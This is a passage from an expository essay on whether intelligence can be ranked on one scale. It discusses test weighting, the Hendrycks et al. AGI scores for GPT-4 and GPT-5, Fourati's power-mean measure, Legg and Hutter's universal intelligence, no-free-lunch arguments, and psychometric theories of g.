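$$B: \; 0.6 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 55 = 59$$

A ranks first whenever mathematics gets more than about 48% of the total weight and translation and office work split the rest equally.

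Examiners can easily choose weights without noticing. If they had marked mathematics out of 300, left the other tests at 100 and added up the marks, A would have beaten B by 330 to 295. This marking scheme is the same as giving mathematics a weight of 0.6.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Suppose system C scores 50, 60 and 40. B is at least as good as C on every test and better on two of them, so B *dominates* C. No choice of weights can put C ahead of B unless some ability gets a negative weight. If neither of two systems dominates the other, each is better at something and will come out ahead if that ability gets enough weight.

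Dominance becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. If scores on different tests were unrelated and there were no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems dominated the other would be $2 \times (1/2)^n$ for $n$ tests. That is one in four for three tests and one in 512 for ten. If abilities are positively correlated, dominance is more common than this and the choice of weights matters less.

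### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. They imagine someone who sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights each type, measures a system on all of them and combines the results. The formula might give a low total to any system that is very bad at something important. Under this Model X, a system might have an intelligence of 3.56. But they say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

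This is right about A and B, but it's too strong as a claim about every pair of systems. Any Model Y that uses the same three tests must still put B at least level with C. A defender of the argument could add a test that C is good at, and if we allow every conceivable task, almost no system does at least as well as another on all of them. A pocket calculator beats a person at long division, and as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, people can't detect electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. But a model that ranked the calculator above the person would have to give arithmetic an enormous weight, and it would be clearly less plausible than one that didn't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. So their argument shows that many pairs of systems have no fixed order, which is enough to defeat the claim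 that every mind has a place on one scale.

A natural reply is that a useful scale only needs to suit a stated purpose. Statisticians who measure inflation weight bread and rent by how much households spend on them. These weights aren't arbitrary, even though they aren't intrinsic to the goods. Likewise, a company that wants a machine to handle its foreign correspondence has good reason to give translation most of the weight.

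Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they describe general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. On this view, people can still score systems, but they must give up the claim that one ranking holds for all purposes. A company with foreign correspondence will prefer B, a mathematics department may prefer A, and neither is wrong about which is more intelligent.

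### Ten domains at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to give AI systems a single score, defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who also co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. The paper takes ten domains of ability from a model that psychologists developed from human test scores and gives each 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

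Each domain contains narrower abilities with their own tasks. A general knowledge question might ask whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. To test long-term memory storage, a grader could ask the system to summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks and leave people to judge the answers, so anyone can grade a new system and dispute someone else's grades. Their summary gives these results for two of OpenAI's models:

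| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **58** |

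GPT-5's total has a small inconsistency, because the summary awards it 5 points for working memory but the detailed scores for that domain add up to 4. Hendrycks and colleagues give the total as 57% on the project's website.

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains and in every narrower ability within them. It therefore dominates GPT-4, and no Model Y built from these tests can reverse the order. The size of the gap, however, depends on the weights. It is 31 points with equal weights, but would be 10 if only general knowledge counted and zero if only speed did.

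Weighting the domains equally also produces odd weights for the abilities within them. Planning is worth 1 point of the 100, while the quality of the system's synthesised voice is worth 3. Few people setting out to measure intelligence would choose those numbers, but they result from giving hearing and reasoning ten points each and then dividing the points within each domain.

Leaving out a domain is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory domains, such as smell and touch, from the human model. If those six counted equally with the others and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall from 58% to about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude them because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs, but this is still a choice. *Definitional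 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychologists who developed the human model did not have a verdict about AI in mind, but the people who adapted its tests for machines and set the weights did, so they should disclose those choices.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend reporting the ten separate scores along with the total. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) go further and want profiles to include traits that ability tests usually miss, such as whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it out of a correct answer. These traits matter a good deal to someone deciding how closely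 to supervise a model, even if they don't change its ranking.

The score also partly measures similarity to people. A system gets no extra credit for exceeding the standard in a domain, so GPT-5 would still have 10 points for mathematics if it were a thousand times better at it. That makes sense for finding out which ordinary human abilities a machine lacks, but less sense for measuring intelligence in general, because a machine that was brilliant in some unfamiliar way could get a low score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, aren't the standard instead.

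Both totals also describe old models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and neither total can be used as a score for GPT-6 Astra. A newer system could score very differently, especially if it can store what it learns from one day to the next.

### How far strength may offset weakness

An average lets a system's strengths make up for its weaknesses, so ten points for mathematics and none for memory count the same as five for each. This is called *compensability*. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati (2025) argues that a measure of general intelligence should allow much less of it, because abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. In Fourati's view, a system with one catastrophic gap isn't general, however high its average.

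His measure uses a family of averages called power means. If $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ are a system's scores in $n$ domains, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left( \frac{t_1^p + t_2^p + \cdots + t_n^p}{n} \right)^{1/p}, \quad \text{where } t_i \text{ is the larger of } s_i \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

The formula first replaces any score below a small floor, $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$. It then raises each score to the power $p$, averages the results and raises that average to the power $1/p$. With $p = 1$ this gives the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average that Hendrycks and colleagues use. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, so Fourati uses the value it approaches there, the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. With $p = -1$ the result is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls further the result approaches the system's lowest score.

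The lower the exponent, the more an uneven profile reduces the combined score. System B from the start of this section, whose scores are nearly level, gets about 58 from the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. System A, whose scores are uneven, gets 50, 42 and 35 respectively.

Fourati doesn't want to pick one exponent, so he averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{-1}^{1} \text{AGI}_p \, dp$$

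By this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is 0%.

The 16% deserves a closer look. GPT-5 has a zero for long-term memory storage, and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so the true geometric mean is zero. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces the zero with a floor of $10^{-6}$, or one ten-thousandth of one per cent. The other nine scores contribute a factor of about 0.625, so

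$$\text{AGI}_0 \approx 0.625 \times \varepsilon^{1/10}$$

With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ this comes to 0.157, which matches Fourati's figure. With a floor of 1% it comes to 0.394. The other results move as well:

| GPT-5 | Floor of 0.0001% (Fourati) | Floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 39% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% |
| Average over exponents | 24% | 36% |

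The graders award whole points out of ten, and no such test could tell an ability of 1% from one of 0.0001%, although Fourati describes the floor as the lowest ability that the tests can detect. GPT-5's headline score therefore depends heavily on a difference that nobody measured. The choice of floor also affects scores within domains. Fourati reports that GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% under a weighted geometric mean of its parts, because the model scored zero for adapting to unstated rules. With a floor of 1%, it would fall only to about 48%.

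Fourati also imagines a future model that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is 61%, only three points higher than GPT-5's, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to 55%. The large rise comes from the formula, though Fourati takes it to illustrate how general intelligence works, with one repair improving the whole system. To find out whether better memory would help a model reason or plan, researchers would have to improve a model's memory and then test its reasoning and planning.

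As a further check, Fourati notes that GPT-5's strongest version scored roughly 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support, because he uses a different test for each model, and 24% of the way to an educated adult isn't the same quantity as 24% of puzzles solved. GPT-5's result would also be twice its ARC-AGI-2 score if the floor were 1%.

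The case for caring about compensability is stronger when there are no zeros. Fourati applies his method to 17 benchmark scores that Google DeepMind published for several models in late 2025. DeepMind's own Gemini 3 Pro does best, at 67% averaged over the exponents. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2% to 56.5%, but Claude has the higher geometric mean, 42.3% to 39.7%. No floor is involved in this reversal, which is mainly due to one test of locating things on a computer screen, where Claude got 36.2% and GPT-5.1 only 3.5%.

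Which average is better depends partly on the job. Someone who wants a machine to operate a computer should care a great deal about the 3.5%, but someone who wants help with a proof can ignore it. For some purposes we should use an exponent above 1, which gives more weight to the highest scores. At $p = 3$, system A beats B by about 64 to 58, and A might well be the better choice for a mathematician who never asks it to do office work. Fourati considers only exponents up to 1 because he assumes that generality means balance.

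Strength in one ability sometimes makes up for weakness in another, as when a forgetful person keeps a good diary. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several such workarounds in language models. For example, developers give a model a very large working memory so that it can read a whole body of code each time instead of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If so, strengths make up for weaknesses fairly well on short tasks but poorly on long ones, so no single exponent can be right for both.

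### Every computable environment, with simpler ones counting more

Perhaps the trouble is that all of these lists are too short. If we could test a system in every possible environment, and had a principled reason to give some environments more weight than others, there might be no Model Y left. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter try to do exactly this. Their informal definition, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, has an exact counterpart:

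$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with total rewards of at most 1.
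- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, or the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ weights each environment by the length of its shortest program. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a game that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. This follows Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, and keeps the total finite even though the list of environments is infinite. It also replaces thousands of separate decisions about weights with one rule.

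No one can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can find $K$ for every environment. This is a serious obstacle to using $\Upsilon$ as a test, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that practical problems remained. But $\Upsilon$ could still define a true ranking even if we can only estimate it.

A worse problem with the rule is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A game that takes a page of code in one language might take a single word in another that has the game built in. To define $K$, we therefore have to choose a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

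The choice of reference machine can change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent P earns 0.9 at chess and 0.1 in a maze, while agent Q earns 0.3 and 0.8. If the shortest program on one machine is 2 bits long for chess and 4 bits long for the maze, their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and P beats Q by 0.23 to 0.13. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, Q beats P by 0.22 to 0.08.

Changing the machine provably alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the size of a program that translates from one machine's language into the other's. This difference is negligible for many purposes, but here the length is in an exponent, so a difference of 1,000 bits could multiply an environment's weight by $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$.

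Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer could run, however stupid, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like. Suppose an agent only ever types the letter A, and an environment gives full reward as long as the agent types A but nothing ever again once it types anything else. If the reference machine has an extremely short program for this environment, the environment gets almost all the weight, so the agent scores close to the maximum.

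Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other in the set of all computable environments, because for any way of behaving, some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives. Testing agents in every environment therefore gives us no ranking until we choose a reference machine.

A defender of the measure can fairly say that nobody would choose a machine with that environment built in, and we could insist on a simple and natural one. But how simple a machine is depends on the language we use to describe it, so we would then have to choose a language. Any reasonable choice of machine may well rank a person above a program that types A. Legg and Hutter reduce the problem of weights to that one choice, but it can still change the order of P and Q, which is where we would want a measure to help.

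### No free lunch, and general against universal

Some critics think that the whole idea of a general intelligence conflicts with a theorem. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved several results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. They considered procedures that search for good solutions by trying one option after another. For any two such procedures $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

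Here $f$ is a problem, which assigns a value to each of a finite set of options, $m$ is the number of options the procedure tries without repeats, and $d$ is the list of values it finds. The sums run over every possible problem. If all problems are equally likely, both procedures are equally likely to produce any given list of results, so a clever search does no better on average than a blind one.

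In a small example, each of three boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. Opening any two boxes finds at least one coin in six of the eight, and no plan for choosing the boxes can do better. But if you learn that the first box is always empty, only four arrangements remain. Opening the first two boxes then finds a coin in two of the four, while opening the last two finds at least one in three of the four, so skill in choosing boxes can now make a difference.

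In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue that definitions of AGI covering every computable task describe something infeasible. Restating the point in terms of resources, they reason that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. Their co-author Yann LeCun is a leading AI researcher and a long-standing critic of the term AGI.

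They also deny that human beings are general. They argue that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, and that we can't see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that easily beats him.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered an earlier version of this argument in December 2025, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in all computable environments, which nobody claims people can do. Hassabis uses general intelligence to mean the ability, in principle, to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* quotes him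 as saying that brains are "in fact extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general in his sense, because with finite time, memory and attention we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis is right that the theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary idea of general intelligence. It gives every possible problem equal weight, and nearly all possible problems are noise. Take the task of answering yes or no to every string of twenty zeros and ones. There are about a million strings, so there are roughly $10^{315{,}653}$ such tasks, and almost none has a rule much shorter than the full list of answers. Because there is nothing to learn in those tasks except the list, failing to learn them doesn't make a system less general. The tasks that people and machines actually face share a lot of structure, and the theorem doesn't settle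 whether one system could be better than another at all of them.

The theorem also doesn't directly refute Legg and Hutter's definition, because their weights favour simple environments. Goldfeder and colleagues separately object that no finite system could perform strongly across the vast range of environments the definition covers. That is true, but it shows only that no real system could get a perfect score. The definition can still rank systems that score lower.

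Hassabis's own standard, however, is too easy to meet. A laptop could compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, and so could a clerk with a rule book and enough time and paper. If that is what "general" means, a genius is no more general than the clerk. We want to know how much a system can learn with the time and data it actually has, and here Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument.

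They also make a sensible case for specialists. When tasks share structure, training on one can improve a system's performance on another, but unrelated tasks can compete for capacity and make performance on each worse. They cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to show what a system can achieve by concentrating on one problem, and they doubt that a machine that also folded laundry would predict those shapes as well. But this argument is about how well a system can do a single task, and an office that could afford only one machine might reasonably prefer one that is second best at forty jobs.

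Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure such a system by how quickly it learns new skills, which is close to the computer scientist François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. This avoids counting what a system can already do. But one system may learn languages quickly and chemistry slowly, while another does the reverse, and deciding which adapts faster then requires weighting the skills. Goldfeder and colleagues consider only tasks with "utility" and leave others to define the term, so whoever defines it will also be choosing the weights.

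## Correlations between mental tests in people

People who do well on one mental test tend, to a surprising extent, to do well on the others, which makes the choice of weights matter less. Psychologists have studied this pattern for more than a century, and it is the best reason to think that human minds, at least, can be ranked on a single scale.

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman tested children at a village school in Berkshire and at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. They had to say which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker or which of two weights was heavier. He then compared the results with the children's schoolwork. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, while 0 means that they have no such relationship. These are the correlations for the preparatory school:

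| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

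Every correlation is positive, even the one between telling tones apart and doing mathematics. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*.

Spearman thought that the raw figures understated the connection, because errors of measurement weaken correlations. He corrected for this by dividing the average correlation between two groups of tests by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. For the village school this gives

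$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.25}} \approx 1.02$$

Spearman concluded that what the measures of intelligence had in common was exactly what the sensory tests had in common. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have. The check is ingenious, but the sample of 24 village children was still small, and no real correlation can exceed 1.

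Results like these led Spearman to propose that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they all draw on one common function "or group of functions". He added that the idea needed far more evidence before anyone accepted it.

### How to extract a first principal component

Later researchers have often summarised such tables with a *first principal component*. They first rescale the tests so that each has a variance of 1, variance being a measure of how much people's scores differ. They then look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. If test $i$ has weight $w_i$, and tests $i$ and $j$ correlate at $r_{ij}$, the variance of the sum is

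$$\sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j r_{ij}, \quad \text{where } \sum_i w_i^2 = 1$$

The condition on the right prevents bigger weights alone from inflating the variance. The largest variance the sum can have under this condition is the first eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. Since $n$ rescaled tests have a total variance of $n$, the first component accounts for a share $\lambda_1 / n$ of it.

For Spearman's six measures, $\lambda_1$ is about 4.10, so the first component accounts for about 68% of the variance. Classics correlates with this component at 0.94 and music at 0.72. These correlations are called *loadings*.

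When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the best weights are equal and the share is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{n} = \frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 5.5/10, or 55%, of the variance. This share also depends on the number of tests, so it can be large even when the correlations are weak. With two tests that correlate at only 0.2, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance.

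Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that the average correlation between human ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40% to 60% as the usual share for the first component. Psychologists call this dominant dimension the general factor, or *g*. (Factor analysis, a related method, separates what tests share from what is peculiar to each, so it usually gives *g* a somewhat smaller share.)

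The positive manifold has exceptions. *g versus c* points out that tables for individual test items often contain low, zero or negative correlations, and suggests that test makers could remove the items responsible. That may be reasonable if the items are badly written. But if test makers remove items because they don't fit a general factor, the remaining items will naturally fit it better.

### Why *g* is a good case for a single axis

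*g* doesn't seem to depend heavily on which tests a psychologist chooses. If it did, it would be no better than an arbitrary average. Krakauer reports that general factors from independently constructed batteries correlate at above 0.95. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* concludes that changing the battery doesn't change people's ranking much. Reweighting the tests in a broad battery will therefore usually leave people in nearly the same order.

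*g* also predicts academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The tests that measure *g* best tend to predict best. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* describes the psychologist Arthur Jensen's finding that, in a widely used adult intelligence test, the parts with higher *g* loadings were generally better at predicting school grades and class ranks. This suggests that *g* accounts for much of the prediction, though the same article argues that other abilities contribute too.

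People's scores relative to their peers also partly persist into old age. An article in The Psychologist reports that about half the variance in measured intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80.

The positive manifold also makes it more common for one person to dominate another, so that their order doesn't depend on how the tests are weighted. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people dominates the other is $2/(n+1)$ for $n$ tests. For ten tests that is about 18%, roughly ninety times the chance for unrelated tests.

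In more than four pairs in five, each person is still better than the other at something. And if *g* accounts for half the variance in a test, the person with more *g* will beat the other on that test only about three times in four. That is accurate enough for an employer choosing among hundreds of strangers, but much less useful for deciding which of two siblings should do the taxes.

### Thomson's dice

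That *g* exists as a statistical summary is not very controversial, but its cause is disputed. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying function, and psychologists have since suggested mental speed, working memory and various properties of the brain as candidates. But tests can correlate without any single thing affecting them all.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed this with dice. Suppose you throw a set of dice and write down the total. You then leave half of them on the table, throw the rest again and write down the new total. Over many rounds, the two totals correlate at one-half. More generally, if two totals use $n_1$ and $n_2$ dice and share $s$ of them, the correlation is

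$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

Thomson used 145 dice to imitate ten mental tests. Of the dice, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 each counted towards several tests, but never more than five. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's check for a general factor.

Spearman complained that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance, which was true. But random overlaps work as well. Imagine a large pool of $N$ mental elements, such as bits of knowledge or habits of thought, whose strengths vary independently from person to person. Each of ten tests adds up a random half of the pool. Any two tests will share about a quarter of the elements, so

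$$r = \frac{N/4}{\sqrt{(N/2)(N/2)}} = 0.5$$

The first component then accounts for 5.5/10, or 55%, of the variance, which is well within the range that psychologists find in people. Yet no single ability underlies all ten tests, and only about one element in 1,024 contributes to all of them.

General factors from different batteries would agree closely even if Thomson were right, so their agreement doesn't rule out his account either. If you drew two sets of ten tests from the same pool, their totals would correlate at about 0.91. With twenty tests in each set, the correlation would be about 0.95.

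Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson has merely divided general intelligence into pieces, since each element can contribute to any test and is therefore already a bit of general ability. He has a point, because in the example with random halves, a person's total on the ten tests correlates at about 0.95 with the combined strength of all her elements. The first component measures something real about her, which is her overall strength across the whole pool.

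But this is different from having one ability that affects everything. If mental speed caused *g*, a pill that made people think faster would raise all their scores. In Thomson's model, a pill that strengthened one element would barely change any of them.

Tredoux is more persuasive when he asks how the elements would solve a problem. Many problems have steps that depend on one another, so something has to put the steps in order. Adding up elements doesn't explain how anyone orders the steps.

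*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises three other objections, based on data, that Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, though a narrow test should use few elements. Tests that seem unrelated sometimes correlate more strongly than tests that seem nearly identical, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards. Brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas losing shared elements should affect many tests.

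These are real difficulties for the simple version of the theory, but they depend on our guesses about which tests share elements, and a task that looks narrow may need many elements. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* defends the basic idea by arguing that a test of exactly one process seems impossible to make, so some overlap is inevitable.

### Abilities that help one another grow

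Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, called mutualism. Abilities may start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn make better use of short-term memory.

They borrow their mathematics from ecology, where species can help one another to grow:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i \left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i} \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$$

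Here $x_i$ is a person's level on mental process $i$, and the left side is how fast that level is changing. $a_i$ sets the speed of growth, and $K_i$ is the level the process would reach without help from other processes. $M_{ij}$ is how strongly process $j$ helps process $i$.

In their main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people each have 16 processes. The values of $K_i$ are independent, so a person with a high limit for memory is no more likely to have a high limit for language. Every $M_{ij}$ is 0.05. When growth stops, the level of each process is

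$$x_i = K_i + 0.05 \sum_{j \neq i} x_j, \quad \text{which gives} \quad x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2 \sum_j K_j}{1.05}$$

where the last sum includes all 16 processes. Each final level therefore depends partly on the person's limits for everything. The average process grows to about 12, when it would have stopped at 3 by itself, and any two processes correlate at about 0.5. A standard factor analysis finds one strong general factor.

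As in Thomson's theory, two people can have the same overall score for different reasons. One may have started with exceptionally high limits for memory and the other for language, so their equal scores need not reflect equal amounts of a single thing.

Mutualism also fits a 1949 study by Nancy Bayley, cited by van der Maas and colleagues, which found almost no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and performance at 18. In the model, final levels don't depend on starting levels, so early scores should predict later ones poorly. This is some support for mutualism, but the same result could arise because tests for babies measure rather different things from tests for adults. The simulation shows only that mutual help between abilities could produce a general factor. Studies that train one ability and measure the others can test whether real abilities help one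 another enough to do so.

### Overlapping processes and the attention bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's 2016 *process overlap theory* builds on Thomson's theory and is more specific. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that it includes both executive processes, which many kinds of task use, and processes specific to one domain, such as handling words or shapes. Executive processes include keeping attention on a task and holding information in mind. According to the theory, tests correlate because so many of them need the same executive processes.

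The theory also implies that strength in one ability can only partly make up for weakness in another. Suppose a girl has a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle but only a 50% chance of keeping all its rules in mind. If she needs both, and the two chances are independent, she will solve it 45% of the time. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%. The same difficulty with keeping rules in mind would hold back her verbal reasoning, so her scores on both kinds of test would be lower than her specialised skills alone would suggest.

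The theory has several of these executive processes, and different tests use different combinations of them. No single process need be involved in every test, so the processes are not just *g* under another name. On this view *g* is a consequence of test performance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls a measure of this kind *formative*, as opposed to *reflective*, which means that it measures a cause. A price index is formative because it summarises the prices of bread and petrol without making either of them rise. Several thermometers in a room are reflective because the room's temperature causes all their readings.

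Correlations alone may never show which kind of measure *g* is. *Measuring mental capacity* finds that a modern version of Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different things about the brain. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) also concludes that the correlations won't settle the question. This weakens the single-axis account as a theory of what intelligence is, but hardly affects the use of *g* to predict how well people will do at school.

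### Broad abilities beneath *g*

Spearman already knew that one factor wasn't enough to explain the correlations. At the preparatory school, two measures of Latin had something in common that they did not share with two measures of French. Psychologists now usually arrange abilities in a hierarchy. The best-known version, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, has *g* at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it by Ilić and Gignac's count, and many narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains for AI from this model.

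The two best-known broad abilities are fluid and crystallised. *Fluid ability* is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, such as finding the missing piece in a pattern of abstract shapes. *Crystallised ability* is knowledge acquired from one's culture, such as vocabulary. Raymond Cattell, who drew the distinction, thought that people build crystallised ability by using fluid ability to learn.

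Van der Maas and colleagues report that fluid ability peaks in early adulthood, while crystallised ability tends to keep improving. If a woman of 60 has a larger vocabulary than she had at 25 but is slower at abstract puzzles, she doesn't do better on both at either age. We can still give her one score at each age, but whether she has become more intelligent depends on how we weight the two abilities.

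Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist working in the 1930s, thought that concentrating on *g* concealed such differences. He proposed separate primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, number and spatial visualisation. He could do this with the same kind of data as Spearman because you can describe the same correlations with one large general factor or with several more specialised ones, just as you can turn the axes on a map without moving the towns.

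Defenders of *g* reply that the specialised factors also correlate with one another. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes how this puts *g* back at the top of the hierarchy. This is a good reply to the claim that the primary abilities are unrelated, but it doesn't show that *g* is more real than they are, since the rival theories also predict correlations among broad abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues got a very similar hierarchy by making the mutually beneficial interactions between processes stronger within four groups than between them.

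Howard Gardner went further in 1983, arguing for several distinct intelligences, including musical, spatial, bodily and interpersonal. His evidence came partly from patients who had lost one ability and kept others. Defenders of *g* say that some of Gardner's intelligences, such as bodily skill, are talents rather than intelligence, and that the more intellectual ones correlate. In an early example, musical ability among the boys Spearman studied correlated at between 0.51 and 0.63 with all four school subjects.

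Calling some abilities talents is mainly a decision about what to count as intelligence, and Gardner can reasonably ask why abstract puzzles count and dancing doesn't. The correlations are a better answer, at least where good tests exist. They also allow for striking exceptions. Spearman mentions that the best musician at the school was far from the top intellectually, which we should expect now and then with a correlation of about 0.6. A few such cases can't refute the positive manifold, though musical and mathematical ability can be positively correlated without being the same thing.

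### Variation between people and the number of their abilities

All of these studies compare people with one another. Krakauer emphasises that in psychology "general intelligence" therefore refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. If everyone in a country learned to drive, each person would have one more ability, but the correlations among their other test scores needn't change. And if everyone did equally well on every test, there would be no correlations and therefore no *g*, however many abilities people had.

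The strength of *g* and the level of ability can move in opposite directions. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compared Austrian test-takers from 2005, 2011 and 2018, and found that scores rose while the positive correlations between tests weakened. So the size of the general factor in a population doesn't show whether its members have a wide range of abilities.

In people, *g* is good support for the evidential claim that success at many kinds of task is a sign of something more general. If someone has done well on nine varied tests, we can reasonably expect her to do well on a tenth. But this inference works because of how abilities happen to vary among people, who have similar brains and grow up in broadly similar ways.

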